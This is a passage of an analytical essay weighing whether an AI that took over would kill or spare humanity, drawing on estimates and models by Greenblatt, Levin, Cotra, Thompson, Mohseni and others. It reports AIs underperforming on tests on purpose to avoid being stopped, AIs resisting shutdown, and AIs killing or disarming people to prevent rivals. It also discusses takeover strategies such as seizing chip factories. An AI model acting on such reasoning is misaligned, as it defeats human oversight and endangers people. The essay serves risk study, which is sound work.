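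Yudkowsky expects something closer to the first AI. He argues that a goal covering the whole world is simpler than one with extra limits on space, time and effort. If training gave an AI a hundred jumbled preferences, he thinks at least one of them could probably always be better satisfied with a little more energy. One such preference is enough to make the AI want the whole Sun. But its other preferences might still restrain how it gets the energy. Plenty of people would be glad to own a galaxy, but very few would kill everyone on Earth to get one, because they object to the killing itself, whatever the galaxy is worth. It is much harder to predict whether training would give an AI such an objection, and whether the objection would survive as the AI became far more capable, than to estimate how many galaxies it would lose by waiting a month.

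Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes on deaths from an AI takeover, accepts that sparing humans would take well under a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. But he gives three reasons why a small motive to spare them might not be enough. The AI might be impatient, so that a month now mattered much more to it than a slightly bigger share of the distant future. Several AIs might be racing each other, and any that slowed down to protect people could lose a large part of what it would have won. Finally, the AI might neglect the motive, as companies and governments often neglect very small priorities that have little to do with the rest of their work, though Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely.

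He says impatience would also make takeover less likely. An AI that wanted results soon would gain less from a takeover that took years to produce them, and would have more reason to accept a deal with people.

### Where might a slight preference come from?

The most obvious reason an AI might care about humans is that language models learn from human writing, which Heylighen expects to give them human values. Christiano thinks preferences form in a messy way and that there are many ways an AI could end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. He said he knew of no concrete example of an intelligent system that reliably wouldn't care at all.

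Human behavior is some evidence that an AI might spare humanity if doing so took few resources. Many people are kind to monkeys, even though monkeys can do very little for them in return and evolution didn't select for kindness to monkeys. If kindness to weaker creatures arose by accident once, it might do so again. But humans are only one example, and they evolved in small groups where a reputation for kindness was useful. An AI trained to get high scores for finishing tasks may not develop anything similar. However, developers also train AI to treat people well, so its kindness wouldn't have to arise by accident.

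Other powerful beings might also give an AI a reason to spare us. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might meet aliens who would offer it something in return for keeping humans alive. He also includes acausal trade, a hypothetical bargain between parties who never communicate but can predict each other's behaviour. For example, a civilisation that had kept control of its own AI could run simulations in which other AIs wrongly believed they had defeated their creators, and reward the AIs that spared them. An AI that had taken over Earth might then spare us in case it was in one of these simulations.

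Greenblatt gives such trade a lot of weight. In a later discussion, he put only about a 35% chance on an AI caring enough, for its own reasons, to spend one part in ten billion of its resources on keeping humans alive. He put about a 75% chance on trade providing enough incentive, provided the AI cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

Soares also finds it plausible that an AI would sell human brains to aliens, as stored records of what the brains contained. But he doubts most of the rest, and wrote in the same thread that one version of acausal cooperation had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him. Even if trade works, the buyer may not want what we want. An AI that didn't know who its customers would be might prefer to scan everyone and keep the scans, since it could sell those to almost anybody and rebuild the people later if someone asked for them.

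### Would a curious AI keep humans around?

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, thinks curiosity would protect us. According to Fortune (2023), his theory is that the safest AI would be as curious and truthful as possible, because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". Schmidhuber expects AIs to leave us alone for nearly the opposite reason, that they will find each other more interesting.

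Musk developed the idea in a 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said he didn't think humans would control something vastly more intelligent than they were, but that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see where humanity went next. He argued that humans are more interesting than rocks, and more interesting than robots, because robots are all the same.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objected that rocks are the wrong comparison. An AI would keep humans for their interest only if it found them more interesting than anything else it could do with the same energy and matter. If identical robots bored it, it could build different ones. He also pointed out that an AI that wanted to know where humanity was going would find the question easiest to answer if humanity was going nowhere.

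This is a strong objection to relying on curiosity alone. It is weaker if keeping humans takes few resources, because the AI could study them and still achieve nearly all its other goals. But a curious AI wouldn't need eight billion people. A few thousand, or a large collection of brain scans, might be enough. Curiosity also doesn't imply kindness. Biologists who find fruit flies fascinating have bred them with legs where their antennae should be. Mowshowitz similarly asks whether people would enjoy living in a society that an AI had arranged to be as interesting as possible to itself.

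### Caring in the right way

Soares ended his essay by responding to the hope that an AI would care about us at least a tiny bit. He thinks making an AI care, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He compares us to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after people switched to cars. The remaining horses exist mostly because some people like them. An AI would keep us too if it enjoyed having humans around more than anything else it could make from the same materials, but he thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI.

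In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a small amount of care would be nearly as hard to produce as a large amount, because they don't think of care as a quantity that developers could turn up or down. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time isn't 95% nice. It may have learned something that merely resembles niceness in the situations it met during training, and it won't necessarily give humans a fair share of the universe once it can do what it likes.

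They also argue that an AI's preferences would interfere with each other. People who want to preserve nature might still eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children, or the parasites that eat animals alive, if they had the technology. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change us. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but if it replaced us with an improved version, he would count that as killing us.

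Suppose, though, that an AI picked up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and gave it a billionth of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares list a number of ways this could still go wrong:

- The AI grants any wish that anyone makes, and humanity dies the first time someone wishes for it.
- It fulfils people's wishes for revenge and cruelty along with the nicer ones.
- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
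- It decides that nearly all animals count equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.
- It moves everyone into a computer simulation, where the first person to master the system becomes a permanent dictator.

They don't predict any of these examples. They expect instead that an AI would never come to care about us at all.

A natural reply is that ordinary kindness includes listening. If you try to help someone and they are horrified, you stop and try something else. An AI with even a little of this disposition would notice that people objected to being edited or fed to nematodes. It wouldn't need a complete theory of human values to see that they would rather not die. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that listening to what people say is a very particular way of caring, and that an AI might listen to its own idea of what people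 ought to want. Both arguments are probably partly right. The target is narrow if it has to include everything that makes life worth living, but not dying is one of the simplest and most widely shared things people want.

Their list also mixes extinction with other disasters. Only the wish-granting AI clearly kills everyone, although the nematode paradise might have no room for humans either. People stuck with the values of the 2020s would still be alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a tragedy for humanity to spend eternity in a terrarium when it could have filled the stars, and many people would agree, but that outcome doesn't support the claim that everyone will die.

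### What counts as survival?

An AI that devoted very few resources to sparing humanity might not give people the kind of survival they have in mind. Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive somewhere else, and that keeping their bodies alive would take more than keeping only uploads, digital copies of their minds. He guesses that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources and keeping uploads about a trillionth. An AI with an extremely weak motive to spare people might therefore boil the oceans and keep them in shelters, or scan their brains and let their bodies die.

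Greenblatt's definitions cover some of this. He counts people as dead if an AI uploads them against their will and they wouldn't accept it even after thinking it over, or if the AI changes them into very different people without their informed consent, for instance by rewiring their brains to approve of it. People who agree to be uploaded count as alive. He defines extinction as the death of literally everyone within 300 years because of an AI takeover.

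Many people would draw the line elsewhere. Someone who believes that an upload is only a copy would say that a world of happy uploads contained no survivors. Keeping a few hundred people in a zoo, with no say over where they live or whether they have children, would prevent extinction in the biological sense, just as captive animals do for a species that has vanished from the wild. But it would do very little for the billions who had died. So an argument that an AI would spend a trillionth of its resources on humans is much less comforting than an argument that it would spend a billionth, though both fractions are tiny.

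### Greenblatt's estimate

In his 2025 notes, Greenblatt estimated that if AI took over, there would be a 25% chance of human extinction, and about half of humanity would die on average. He built these estimates from several smaller guesses, and they are judgements because nobody has observed a takeover.

He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks an AI with full power and no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing all of them, most likely as a by-product of its growing industry. He puts the chance of at least a small motive at 85%, and the chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough at 20%:

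chance that a small motive exists and is enough = 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

He also estimates a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive, enough to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on sparing humanity, which would overcome most of the obstacles. This lowers the chance of the motive failing from 20% to about 15%, and raises the result to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. An AI might also not want to expand quickly, which lowers the risk slightly further. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

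He then adds two other reasons an AI might kill people. It might want to kill them or do something equally bad to them, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in its training that it developed strange preferences about them. It might also kill people to win or keep power.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, counting extinction |
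| An AI that wants to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, counting extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

Adding up the middle column gives 24%, which he rounds to 25%.

Most of this depends on Greenblatt's 85% chance that an AI would have some motive to keep humans alive. The remaining 15% is the same as his figure for extinction through industrial expansion. One reader liked the reasoning but put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader gave about 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to acausal trade with humans in other branches of the universe who had solved alignment, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 10–15% raises the chance of extinction from industrial expansion alone to at least 85%. Their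 estimates differ this widely even though both accept that sparing humans would take few resources.

Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In a comment on Soares's essay, he first gave a takeover a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance of killing everyone. That makes the chance of extinction, given a takeover, about one in three. He later edited the comment to put the chance of more than 99% dying at around 20%, which implies a lower chance of extinction than the 25% in his 2025 notes. He changed his mind by thinking more about the arguments, which is reasonable, but it suggests that the difference between 20% and 33% doesn't mean very much.

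### Levin's all-or-nothing estimate

Levin, writing in 2026, admires Greenblatt's work but thinks an AI is likely to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. John-Clark Levin gives these chances for superintelligence in general, whether or not it takes over:

- 63% that it kills less than 1% of people
- 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%
- 29% that it kills everyone, or keeps a tiny fraction of humanity in something like a zoo

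If an AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die. His figures fit together if we assume that the last two outcomes are the ones that involve a takeover, and that half of humanity dies on average in the middle one:

expected share of people killed, given a takeover = (0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) = 89%

On the same assumption, the chance of extinction or a zoo after a takeover is 29/37 (78%), about three times Greenblatt's figure for extinction alone. Some of that gap exists because Greenblatt would count people in a zoo as survivors.

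Levin doubts that billions of people would die passively while industry expanded around them. He expects them to fight back, and either win early or give the AI a reason to kill them all. He also thinks defences tend to work until they fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a massacre until it loses.

He compares the possible outcomes to those of airline accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, about half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill around 35% or 50% of the passengers. A crash has to happen at just the right speed and angle to kill half of them. He thinks a superintelligence would similarly have to be powerful and hostile to just the right degree to kill half of humanity.

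The comparison is less convincing for humanity than for an aeroplane. Passengers sit in the same cabin and hit the ground at the same moment, while people live on every continent and can react to what happens elsewhere. Plagues, famines and wars have usually killed only part of a population, and the RAND team thought an attacker would find the last survivors very hard to reach. Levin answers that a superintelligence might keep getting stronger until it could kill humanity many times over. That could apply to an AI that wanted everyone dead, or to an industry that heated the whole planet, but it applies less to a fight that ended once humans could no longer resist.

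His last reason is that an AI might not act rationally. When current AI systems defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into a confused or malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. He thinks people who discuss this question tend to imagine a perfectly rational AI weighing human lives against distant galaxies instead. If he's right, it may not help us much that sparing us would take few resources.

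### Estimates that measure different things

People often compare such estimates even when they measure different outcomes. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers who work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's future answered a survey before a private summit. Their median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, the same as Greenblatt's, and the mean was 34%. But these estimates weren't conditional on a takeover, and they included futures in which everyone lived but humanity permanently lost control. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% while seeing a significant chance of disempowerment.

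The word "doom" is similarly ambiguous. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of the 21 online forum readers who answered said their definition of doom did not include disempowerment. The sample is tiny, but it shows that two people who both put the chance of doom at 20% may expect very different futures.

| Estimate | What it measures | Does it assume a takeover? | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
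| Greenblatt, 2025 | Everyone dies | Yes | About 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Average share of people who die | Yes | About 50% |
| Levin, 2026 | Everyone dies, or a tiny fraction live in a zoo | No | 29% |
| Levin, 2026 | Average share of people who die | Yes | About 89% |
| Survey, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | No | Median 25% |

The survey respondents are not a random sample either, because people who think AI is harmless seldom work on preventing it from causing human extinction or get invited to such a summit. Even within this group, individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

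The survey and Greenblatt's estimate can both be roughly right. Suppose, for simplicity, that the survey's whole 25% stands for AI takeovers and that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction. The chance of extinction is then 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. If the share ending in extinction were instead the 78% that Levin's figures imply, the chance would be about 20%, though that would include cases where people are kept in a zoo.

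## Would an AI keep humans because they are useful, or remove them because they are a threat?

If every human died tonight, every AI system would stop soon afterwards, because power stations and cooling pumps would fail and nobody would repair them. *The AI apocalypse myth*, an essay on an online forum, argues that an AI that exterminated humanity would therefore be committing suicide. According to the essay, only a suicidal AI would try, and it would have to fight both humans and all the AIs that wanted to survive.

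One reader replied that Uber tried to develop driverless cars even though its income depended on human drivers. The essay's author agreed that AIs will eventually stop needing people, but expected them to be no more murderous than children who have outgrown their parents. That expectation rests on how AIs will feel towards us rather than on our usefulness. The argument from usefulness works only while AI can't run the power stations itself.

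### How long will AI need people?

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), an essay from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR defines the point at which AI would stop depending on humans. A self-sufficient AI population has enough power plants, mines, chip factories and robots to keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to maintain its buildings and power supply, mine high-purity quartz, turn the quartz into silicon and the silicon into chips, and cope with the heat and pollution from its industry. An AI that killed the last human before reaching this point would also be destroying itself. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

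In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when, if ever, AI will stop needing humans. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, thinks there is less than a 10% chance of this happening within 20 years. His median guess is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, which are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week to replace worn-out motors would be a poor replacement for a person.

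Cotra asks whether we could extrapolate the number of robots if everyone agreed that they were good enough and production doubled every year. Starting from 10,000 a year, there would be 100 million robots by the fourteenth year if none broke. Lee accepts that production can grow predictably once it takes off, but says nobody can predict when robots will become reliable enough. About six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but they still aren't everywhere.

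Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in particular technicians' heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on those technicians' work because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

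Lee's examples are a good reason not to assume that a working prototype will soon be in wide use. But they come from a time when humans did nearly all the engineering, and robots would probably improve faster once AI did most of it. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double every year, but that is not an estimate of when full automation will arrive.

AI could also need some people but not most of them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* forecasts that growth will begin with AI directing human workers, before robots take over the physical work. Lee can imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do, perhaps a decade or more before robots can do everything. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be on site when, for example, a machine jams at a mine in Chile. Cotra also guesses that sustaining today's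 AI requires tens of millions of people.

Fifty million people would be about 0.6% of humanity. Even counting their families and the farmers and doctors who looked after them, an AI that needed this many workers could keep operating if most people died. As an AI came to need fewer workers, most people would therefore lose the protection of being needed before the species did. Cotra worries about the point at which an AI needs only thousands of people, because it might then find enough helpers by bribing or coercing a small group.

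### Comparative advantage

Even an AI that could do everything better than people might gain by leaving some of the work to them. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania is worse at both, taking 10 hours for each. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

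| | Without trade | With trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedonia | 30 hot dogs (18 hours) and 30 buns (8 hours): 26 hours | 15 hot dogs (9 hours) and 60 buns (16 hours): 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 30 hot dogs (30 hours) and 30 buns (20 hours): 50 hours | 45 hot dogs: 45 hours |

In the right-hand column, Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries end up with the same food as before, for less work. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. At two buns per hot dog, each country therefore spends less time making what it trades away than it would spend making what it gets.

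If Freedonia is the AI and Sylvania is humanity, this looks very reassuring. However, the calculation counts only hours of work, and assumes that the Sylvanians will be there whatever happens. Sylvanians also have to eat, and they live on land that Freedonia could use for something else. A purely selfish Freedonia, if it were strong enough to take over, would keep them only if:

value of their work > value of the best other use of what they consume

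Comparative advantage implies that a person's work would be worth something to the machines, but not that it would be worth more than what they give up by keeping that person. Suppose the work is worth $5,000 a year to the machines, while solar panels on the land that grows the person's food would bring in $8,000 a year after costs. The machines would then lose $3,000 a year by keeping the person.

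Comparative advantage didn't protect horses. They never lost it, since there must always have been some job at which a horse compared least badly with a tractor, but the work of most horses was no longer worth the cost of their hay, stables and pasture. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the European conquest of the Americas, where the possibility of profitable trade didn't protect Native Americans from Europeans who expected to profit more from their land.

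The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that most people may still have well-paid jobs when AI is better at everything, because AI will always be scarce. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reports that Smith himself notes an exception. If energy is all it takes to make more computing power, starving humans and using the energy for AI could be advantageous. Nate Soares makes a more extreme version of this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he writes that people keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the parts of a cow into something more useful. Similarly, he argues, an AI that was good enough at rearranging matter could make a better trading partner out of a human's atoms.

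The comparison with horses is also limited because people, unlike horses, own land and could own shares in the machines. They might live on the income without working. The economist Robin Hanson hopes for a retirement of this kind. If he is right, people won't need to be useful as long as somebody makes a powerful AI respect their property.

### A ruler that wants something to tax

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, accepts many of the pessimists' assumptions and still finds reasons for a superintelligence to show restraint. Thompson imagines one that cares only about paperclips. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either trade for it or steal it.

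While governments can still punish the AI, it trades instead of stealing, provided that people would lose more by ignoring a theft than by punishing it. Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People it steals from can move what they have left to a rival's territory, so an AI that wants zinc next year has a reason to take only some of it now.

Next, he removes the rivals. Nobody can escape, but the AI still depends on people to make next year's zinc. Thompson borrows here from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power will tax his subjects rather than plunder them. Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything this year, s what it gets in each later year from people who have lost the will to produce, and T what it could collect every year as a tax. If zinc next year is worth δ times as much to the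 AI as zinc now, with δ between 0 and 1, it prefers taxes when:

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose a superintelligence could steal 100 tonnes this year and 10 tonnes every year afterwards, or tax 40 tonnes every year. Let δ be the value it places on a tonne next year relative to a tonne this year. It taxes if 90δ is at least 60, so δ must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to tax, because software has no natural lifespan.

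Finally, he considers an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. People can then protect themselves by producing barely enough to live on, which leaves no extra zinc for the AI to steal. If it wants more, it has to pay in advance. An AI too impatient to do this leaves people alone, so they survive but stay poor. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the AI nor get away from it, and the AI doesn't care about the future. He therefore warns against making AI short-sighted, which some researchers have suggested as a way to stop it from seeking power.

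Thompson accepts that an AI ruler might enslave people, but he expects a patient slave-owner to provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that these raised output.

However, his AI can't replace people. It can only rob, tax, trade with or ignore them. Suppose we add replacement to the zinc example. The AI seizes the 100 tonnes and spends the equivalent of 120 tonnes building robots, which yield 60 tonnes a year from the second year onwards. The table shows each plan's total value to the AI, counting later zinc at its reduced value.

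| Value of zinc one year later (δ) | Tax people | Rob people | Replace people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 80 | **110** | 40 |
| 0.7 | **133** | 123 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | **520** |

An impatient AI robs people, and a somewhat patient one taxes them. Patience protects people in Thompson's model because they are the only source of zinc. Once robots are a better source, a very patient AI replaces people, because it is willing to wait for the gains from switching to robots.

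Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from humans but pollutes their surroundings, and suggests that humanity might pay it to pollute less. This could work if people still had something the AI wanted, but a truly self-sufficient AI may not want anything they could offer.

### What if the AI can produce nearly as much alone?

Mohseni asks how large a share of the world's resources an uncaring AI would let people have. In this model, the AI needs people to some degree, and it produces less if they get too little to keep their labour and institutions going. It will agree to give them a share only if it still ends up with more than it could produce on its own:

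largest share it will give up = 1 − (its output without people ÷ its output with them)

Suppose that people need 10% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI could produce only 60% as much without them, it would be willing to give them up to 40%. If it could produce 95% as much without them, it would give them no more than 5%, and they would be worse off than before. These limits depend on how much the AI needs people. They would be the same for an AI a thousand times more productive, since its output with people and its output without them would both be a thousand times larger.

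People can also get a larger share by threatening to do damage. If they could destroy 8% of what the second AI in the example can produce, it would give up as much as 13%, which is enough. But the damage they can threaten has to grow as fast as the AI's economy. If that economy became 100 times larger and people could do no more damage than before, they could destroy only 0.08% of it.

Needing people doesn't guarantee that an AI will treat them well. If it has a strong bargaining position, it might offer them little more than they would get if talks broke down. That could be much less than they have now if the AI could ruin their farms in the meantime. Workers and companies might also undercut each other. If ten countries can all supply the chips an AI needs, they have to compete on price, even if the AI would stop working without chips. A single country that controlled the whole supply could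 demand far more, but the rest of humanity would then have to hope that it shared.

This model also suggests an answer to *The AI apocalypse myth*, which says the idea of AI exterminating humans is as silly as the idea of humans eradicating their own mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with energy. Mohseni points out that the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria. It no longer needed them because it had acquired another way to do the essential job they still performed.

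Mohseni's standard is whether people live as well as they did before AI, which is much more demanding than survival because people could become much poorer without dying out. Mohseni also agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything they have. So the model shows that trade stops protecting people once they add too little, but not whether the AI would then harm them. It also assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. That seems likely if robots keep improving, though new kinds of work for humans could slow it down.

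### Natural selection among AIs

An AI that cared about people might give them more than it had to. Mohseni worries that it would then have fewer resources for copying itself, so selfish AIs would spread faster. If caring AIs give people 10% of their resources and inspectors catch half of the selfish AIs, the inspectors would have to confiscate at least 20% of what each one they catch owns to keep selfish AIs from spreading faster than caring ones.

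Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe how helpful behaviour could survive this kind of competition. Copies of the same AI share code and hardware, so a single failure can hit all of them at once. People then repair some of the AIs, and they may favour those that have helped them. Helping people takes resources that an AI could have used to copy itself, but it may improve the AI's chance of being repaired after the next failure.

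Suppose that people always recognise the helpful AIs and reward them only with repairs. Evolution then favours AIs that spend this share of their activity on helping people:

helpful share = p/c − (1 − p) × (AI's own repair capacity ÷ human repair capacity)

In this formula, p is the chance of a general failure in each generation of AI, and c is the fraction of an AI's resources that helping takes. If the result is negative, the share of activity spent on helping is zero. With p at 2% and c at 10%, AIs that can't repair themselves spend 20% of their activity on helping. That share falls to about 10% if their own repair capacity is a tenth of what people provide, and to zero if it is about a fifth. So the AIs stop helping while people still provide about five-sixths of the total repair capacity. This is a serious problem for the view that AIs will treat us well as long as they need us.

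The AIs might reach that point by investing in their own repairs, or there might be too many of them for humans to repair adequately. People might also stop checking which AIs are helpful. Checking takes effort and everyone benefits from it, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Punishing selfish AIs can help, but if the inspectors make mistakes, very heavy penalties may favour AIs that only look helpful.

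In Lo and Zhao's model, AIs that can't repair themselves can't drive humanity to extinction, because a shrinking human population does fewer repairs and the AIs collapse first. Once the AIs can outgrow humanity without any human repairs, people survive only if enough AI activity is helpful. Between these two cases, the outcome can depend on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of failures, human growth pulled far enough ahead to keep the AIs helpful in 52% of runs.

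The extinctions in Lo and Zhao's model follow partly from its assumptions that whatever AIs do for themselves harms people and that the harm grows as AIs outnumber them. Anyone who expects most machines to work in the asteroid belt would reject this. The model is more informative about how easily AIs' help to people can disappear, although a single superintelligence that prevented competitors from arising wouldn't be subject to selection among competing AIs.

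### People could build another superintelligence

People might still be a threat to an AI that no longer needed them, because they could build a rival superintelligence. The AI could guard against this by watching everyone on Earth, but they would keep trying to outwit it. In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that killing them sounds much easier.

The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed in the comments, arguing that even several superintelligent police for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive. As a rough check, suppose each of eight billion people had ten guards that used a kilowatt each, about as much as one of today's best AI chips. The guards would need 80,000 gigawatts, about as much as growing everyone's food under lamps. That is a tiny fraction of what an AI could get from a Dyson swarm, but more than it could get from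 Earth's power stations if it had just taken them over.

Shulman's reply shows that a very powerful AI wouldn't have to kill people to be safe from them, but it would still need a reason to guard them instead. If the AI is indifferent to people, it will choose whatever takes the least effort, and killing them once may take less than feeding and guarding them forever. If it cares about them even a little, or hopes to trade with them, that could be enough reason to keep them alive when guarding them is easy.

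The AI could also take away the tools people need to build a rival. Nobody can build a superintelligence without a huge number of advanced chips, and only a few factories in the world make them. An AI that seized those factories and the big data centres would set people back a long way. If Lee is right that restarting the chip industry could take decades even with the machines intact, it would take longer without them. Seizing the machines would be far less work than watching or killing eight billion people. The delay wouldn't satisfy an AI that planned for millions of years, but such an AI could use those decades to become strong enough that a rival built by humans no longer mattered.

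### People caught in a fight

Christiano thinks people would pose little threat to a powerful AI. In his reply to Soares, he wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. He is more worried about AIs that are not yet secure.

He considers a war between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Suppose one AI rules the world and could finish building its industry two days sooner by ruining Earth's farmland. It gains almost nothing by hurrying, since the rest of the universe will still be there. But if two AIs are racing to build armies, finishing two days earlier might win the war, so each has a reason to ruin the farmland. Neither has to want people dead, and both might have preferred to spare them without the war.

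A weak AI still struggling for control might kill people for similar reasons. It might threaten a city to make a government back down, and then carry out the threat. Killing people might also be its only reliable way to stop them from fighting back. Neither case depends much on what an AI could save by killing humans in peacetime, which Christiano puts at no more than a billionth of its resources.

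Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, people would have fewer chances to play one AI off against another, which is what they do in Thompson's model. Another commenter expected that even if there were several AIs, they would cooperate against humanity. He compared them to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still conquered most of the world.

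A war might also stop short of extinction, since the winner would have little reason to hunt for survivors. Greenblatt first commented that a war between AIs and humanity was fairly likely but probably wouldn't kill more than 99% of people, then revised the comment to say it might.

### Coexistence in nature

More hopefully, animals with conflicting interests often live near each other without fighting to extinction. In the highlands of Ethiopia, wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys. They could easily eat the young monkeys but leave them alone, because an attack would end their access to the herd. Humans and jellyfish can hurt each other, but humans can swim somewhere else much more easily than they can rid the sea of jellyfish. Rival criminal gangs also tend to divide up a city eventually, because a war would ruin both sides.

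On this view, greater intelligence doesn't make extermination more likely. It would help an AI kill people, but it would also help it avoid them, defend itself against them, or find something worth trading. For instance, an AI that can talk to us could strike bargains with us that we could never strike with ants.

This is a useful corrective to the idea that a stronger party always destroys a weaker one. But people have never been able to remove all the jellyfish, so the survival of jellyfish is weak evidence of restraint. People have sometimes wiped out serious threats when they could. They eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, though they keep samples of the virus in two laboratories, and farmers and hunters wiped out Britain's wolves centuries ago. The species that live alongside humans today are also a biased sample, because they leave out the other human species and the many large animals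 that disappeared as people spread around the world.

An AI that spares people might later face a second superintelligence that they built. A wolf that spares a monkey doesn't run this risk, because monkeys can't build anything more capable than themselves. Rival states may be a better comparison. They often live with a threat for decades, but sometimes attack because they expect the other side to be stronger later.

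### Need and fear change as the AI gets stronger

The most dangerous period may fall between the stage when an AI is weak, depends on people and is vulnerable to them, and the stage when it is so strong that it doesn't need them and they pose little threat to it.

| The AI's position | Does it need people? | Can people threaten it? | What this means for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It relies on human workers for power, chips and repairs | Yes, perhaps tens of millions of them | Yes | It can't kill everyone and survive, but a struggle for control could kill many |
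| It is self-sufficient, but people could still damage it or build a rival | No | Yes | It has the most to gain by removing them |
| It has resources far beyond Earth's | No | Hardly at all | It has little reason to kill them in self-defence, and little practical use for them |

The length of the middle stage depends on whether an AI first becomes self-sufficient or takes control. Cotra thinks an AI might take over the world while it still needed people to do physical work. It would then have to keep many of them alive while it disarmed them. By the time robots could replace them, they might no longer be a threat, in which case the middle stage would never happen. If companies automated their mines, factories and power stations first, an AI could become self-sufficient while governments still had armies and other laboratories were still building AI. The AI would then have more reason to attack,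 although those armies would also make an attack riskier.

An AI in the last row of the table could still endanger people for reasons other than self-defence, by overheating the planet or blocking the Sun. An AI in the middle row might decide that attacking people was too risky. Thompson's arguments about punishment and trade apply best to the first row, where people can still impose terms.

People in the first row might try to use that power to make a deal, letting the AI become stronger in return for a promise to treat them well afterwards. Mohseni's model includes this situation. The AI can't easily make a promise that will still bind it once nobody can enforce it, and people who expect it to break the promise will prefer to halt AI development, even if both sides could have gained from continuing. A mechanism that made the promise binding would solve the problem, but people would have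 to build it while they could still say no, and it would have to hold an AI that might later be clever enough to evade it.

The possibility of being stopped also gives the AI a reason to hide how capable it is. In Mohseni's model, every highly capable AI deliberately does badly on tests if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such AIs are rare enough, and the chance of getting caught is small enough. This includes AIs that want to help people, since they too would rather continue than be stopped. Catching an AI hiding its abilities would therefore show people that it was capable, but not whether it was dangerous.

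## What does the behaviour of current AI systems show?

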